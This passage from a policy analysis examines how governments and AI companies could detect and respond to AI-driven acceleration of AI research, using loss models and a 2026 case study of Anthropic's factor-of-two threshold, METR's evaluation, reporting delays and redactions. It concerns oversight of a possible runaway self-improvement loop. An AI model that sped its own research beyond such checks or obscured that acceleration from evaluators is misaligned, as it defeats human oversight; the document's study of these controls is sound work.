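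The Institute for Progress proposes that near-term measures should have low costs, or clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. This criterion directly supports the split. Hiring experts into government and strengthening defences against cyberattacks and epidemics both meet it, because they would be useful even without a runaway. The institute's four other criteria are that measures should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

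Less burdensome steps are also easier to agree on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees were split on regulatory red lines, but nearly all favoured transparency-based measures.

This example shows how much the split can reduce losses. Suppose a runaway has begun, with a 10% chance that research reaches the tenfold pace in month 8 (the fast case) and a 90% chance that it does so in month 14 (the typical case). The response takes six months, with four to prepare by drafting the order and labelling research jobs, and two to impose the limit. The loss is 100 units for each month of unnecessary limits, 5 for each month of unnecessary preparation, and 1,900 for each month the limit is late.

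With everything on the fast schedule, preparation starts in month 2 and the limit takes effect in month 8. The limit is on time in the fast case and six months early in the typical one, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 6 × (100 + 5) = 567. With everything on the typical schedule, preparation starts in month 8 unless evaluators recognise the fast case before then. Under the split, preparation starts in month 2, but officials impose the limit early only if evaluators recognise the fast case.

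| Plan | Fast case recognised in month 6 | Month 7.5 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the fast schedule | 567 | 567 | 567 |
| Everything on the typical schedule | 760 | 1,045 | 1,140 |
| Preparation on the fast schedule, limit when needed | 27 | 312 | 597 |

If evaluators recognise the fast case in month 6, the split has almost no downside, because the limit arrives on time in both cases. Month 7.5 is more realistic for monthly scores on a progress index, since the pace doubles after about four and a half months and the change takes another three to appear in the scores. The limit is then a month and a half late in the fast case, but the split is still much better than either alternative. The split and the fast schedule are equally good if recognition comes at about month 8.8, and by month 9 the fast schedule is slightly better.

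Evaluators may also mistake a typical runaway for a fast one. If they do so one time in five in month 7.5, the limit comes 4.5 months early in those cases, which adds 81 units and brings the total to 393. A smaller penalty for lateness favours the split further. If being a month late adds only 300 units, the total is at most 180 for the typical schedule and at most 117 for the split, even if recognition under the split comes in month 9.

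When recognition is slow, a temporary limit may be better than waiting. Suppose officials impose the limit in month 8 in every case and lift it in month 9 if the runaway proves typical. The expected loss is 117 units, plus any loss from lifting the limit and imposing it again later. But a limit slows the research that evaluators are trying to measure, so they may not be able to tell how fast it would have gone. If officials keep the limit because they cannot tell, the expected loss rises back to 567 units. A limit that covers only part of the research and expires on a fixed date leaves evaluators some unrestricted research to measure.

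How well the split works also depends on how much of the lag officials can move into preparation, which is four of the six months in the example. If preparation took only one month and imposing the limit took five, recognising the fast case in month 6 would still leave the response three months late. The expected loss would be 597 units, more than under the fast schedule. Officials should therefore choose early steps by how many months each takes off the time needed to impose the limit.

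## Checking the method against Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold in 2026

The worked examples used estimated delays, but some of these delays can be measured for Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Within about four months of the threshold's current wording taking effect, Anthropic said it had not crossed the threshold, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had, and Anthropic then declared the threshold met.

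### What the threshold requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has been in force since 8 July 2026. Under it, research can meet the threshold in two ways. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or there is "dramatic acceleration". For the second, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce even greater acceleration.

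Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in one year. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at the doubled rate brings an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity is a much lower bar. On the day the new version took effect, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from Anthropic's figures on code output that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' productivity. Some of his colleagues disagree, but even if he is right, that increase would not meet the threshold.

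The wording has changed often. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition of doubling after readers had found it unclear. The July revision established that the threshold is not met if AI is contributing a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing because other sources of progress are fading. That is reasonable for a measure of acceleration, but it means research could become highly automated without triggering the threshold.

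The policy does not require a pause when research crosses the threshold. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems check for threats, systematic alignment assessments, stronger testing of its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. Some of this work began early, including the security projects, which the company had launched by April. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security that could withstand the best-resourced states, but it will not commit to doing this alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

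Anthropic would have to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic has not matched their safety measures. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, so a planner cannot count on either to trigger a delay.

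### The dated record

| Date | Event | Days after 15 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's benchmark scores begin to rise faster | About 9 months before |
| 8 July 2026 | Current wording takes effect | 7 days before |
| 15 July | Coverage date of the August risk report | 0 |
| 12 August | METR starts work at Anthropic | 28 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the risk report | 30 |
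| 29 October | METR finishes its work there | 106 |
| 2 November | Share-offering document: Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | 110 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the risk report | 113 |
| 10 November | Share-offering document: Anthropic has met the threshold | 118 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause in general releases of new advanced models | 138 |

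Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. In the public version of the risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

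Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this figure more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

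METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

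Zinner also compares three versions of the share-offering document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, in the safety report for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the safety report assessed a single model, while the decision also relied on a forecast. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors learned of it from a securities filing before the company had explained it in a safety report.

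### What METR measured

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa notes that they neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

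The main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa explains that much of this range comes from assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The confidence interval does not account for uncertainty about these assumptions or about which models to include.

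With monthly scores and the illustrative noise, the earlier formula for the evaluation delay gave about 8 months as the time needed to narrow the estimate of a doubled pace to between 1.5 and 2.5 times the original. METR had about 12 months of scores and still got a wider interval, so a planner who relied on the formula alone would have expected a precise answer too soon.

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, so the pace could have doubled well before AI was the main cause. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

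Several results imply less acceleration than the headline figure. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Other developers may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 may be too low. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which lowers the baseline. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. That argument is harder to defend when unreleased models are included, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

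The result also applies only to well-specified tasks, whose answers evaluators can grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how far the findings extend to more complex work. News reports can easily omit such qualifications. AP (2026), for example, summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Anthropic largely accepted METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the executive responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information that competitors could use to speed up their own work.

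### Splitting the 113 days

METR started work at Anthropic 28 days after 15 July, worked there for 78 days and published 7 days later. If research crossed the threshold on 15 July, the first 106 days are evaluation delay and the last 7 are reporting delay. The total of 113 days is close to the four months suggested earlier for an outside review.

The 113 days are a rough measure of the time from crossing to warning. 15 July is a coverage date, and research may have crossed the threshold before or after it. METR called a crossing by that date plausible but did not confirm it, so the evaluation delay had not clearly ended even on 5 November. Counting from the change in trend in October 2025 gives about 13 months, but that is probably too long, because AI may not yet have caused much of the speed-up.

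By 14 August, when the public read "not yet", Anthropic's leaders already had a private report that a crossing was plausible. Outsiders learned this 83 days later. Most of their delay therefore came after the company had a relevant estimate, although METR's work also made that estimate more credible.

How serious the 113 days were depends on when runaway acceleration begins. The next table assumes the pace had doubled by 15 July. In the first two rows, the loop is already self-sustaining on that date. The last two rows use the earlier extrapolation of the automated share of research, which puts full automation around April 2027, and assume the pace stays at double until then.

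| When the loop becomes self-sustaining | r | Tenfold pace after 15 July | Time left on 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 2.09 | 3.4 months | None; 10 days too late |
| 15 July 2026 | 1.39 | 7.6 months | 3.9 months |
| April 2027 | 2.09 | 12.4 months | 8.7 months |
| April 2027 | 1.39 | 16.6 months | 12.9 months |

The first case did not happen. It would have brought progress to ten times its old pace by late October, when METR found that the pace had roughly doubled. But nobody could have ruled that case out in July, and an early warning has to work before anyone knows which case is real.

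Anthropic had enough time in all four cases, at least in theory. It had its private estimate within a month. With two weeks to decide and another month to limit its use of AI in research, it would have had a response in place after about 2.5 months. In practice, it took almost four months to declare that it had met the threshold.

A prepared government that relied on METR's publications would need 3.7 months to learn of a possible crossing and another 1.5 months to respond. This total of 5.2 months is short enough in every case except the first. If the government had received the private report on 14 August, it could have responded after about 2.5 months, which is soon enough even in the first case. However, existing reporting laws did not clearly require Anthropic to send the government the figure.

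An unprepared government would need about 11 months after METR's publications to respond, or 14.7 months in total. It would respond in time only in the slowest of the four cases. If the acceleration faded, there would be no deadline, but the government could not count on that.

The factor of two is therefore a usable threshold for the company but a risky one for governments. Anthropic does not appear to have chosen it by subtracting detection and response delays. The company says it intends the threshold to capture the "onset" of dramatic self-improvement, but a warning should come before the onset. An earlier version of the policy required a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped that requirement in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that earlier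 or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding requirements may be sensible, and a lower tier of that kind would help governments most.

### An audit checklist

An auditor can look for five failures in any threshold of this kind.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague baseline | Careful readers reach different verdicts from the same scores | Fix the index, period and models in advance |
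| The company judges its own threshold | Its verdict decides whether outside review is compulsory | Let an independent evaluator declare a crossing |
| Central estimate just under the line | The public report gives a verdict but no probability | Act at a stated probability of having crossed |
| Evidence outsiders cannot see | The conclusion rests on redacted data or private forecasts | Show the full evidence to evaluators and a government |
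| A crossing that starts no action | The company declares a crossing and then considers its implications | Attach a first measure and a deadline |

Anthropic's baseline leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI was 20% higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1.6. The result also changes if the baseline is the rate expected without AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has raised it by a factor of only 1.7. Research would then have to reach 2.4 times its old pace to cross the threshold. But if new ideas are getting harder to find, the expected rate without AI could be lower than the old one, and research would cross the threshold at less than twice its old pace. Cotra reads the same policy and METR's results as showing that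 Anthropic has already crossed it.

The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision about each risk report. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if it has significantly redacted the report and has concluded that a model in it crosses the threshold. A borderline case, where an independent opinion would help most, therefore needs no outside review if the company judges it to be just below the threshold. In August, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could demand an outside audit but had not done so. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR extensive access anyway, but a threshold should not depend on such goodwill.

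With an estimate of 1.97, a verdict of "less than two" can mislead. If the standard error were 0.3 and errors in either direction were equally likely, there would be a 46% chance that the true factor was above two. Anthropic thought its central estimate was probably too high, which lowers the chance, but it still considered a crossing plausible. If the company had agreed to act once the chance reached 20%, it would have responded at an estimate of about 1.75, given the same standard error. This rule would also give the company a reason to improve its measurements, since with less uncertainty it could wait until the estimate was closer to two.

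Both of these judgements are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. The forecasts matter particularly because Anthropic based its November decision on what it expects from those models, and it has not said publicly which models it means or how much acceleration it expects. Allowing a forecast to trigger the threshold is sensible, since benchmark scores arrive only after the research that produced them, but the public cannot tell whether this forecast is well supported or a guess.

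Some of the redacted details could help competitors, so the evidence need not be published in full. A government could receive it in confidence, and several evaluators could check one another's conclusions. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators from multiple organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The terms of that access will matter, because during METR's assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

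The record on the last item is mixed. When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". Twenty days later it paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy did not require this pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that proposes principles for AI legislation and describes the company's voluntary actions towards them.

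The pause may reduce the danger from customer misuse, but it does not by itself limit the internal use of AI that speeds up research. It could also make acceleration harder for outsiders to see, because public indices depend largely on released models. A measure aimed at the acceleration would limit internal use, for example by freezing the share of compute that goes to research agents for 30 days from the declaration.
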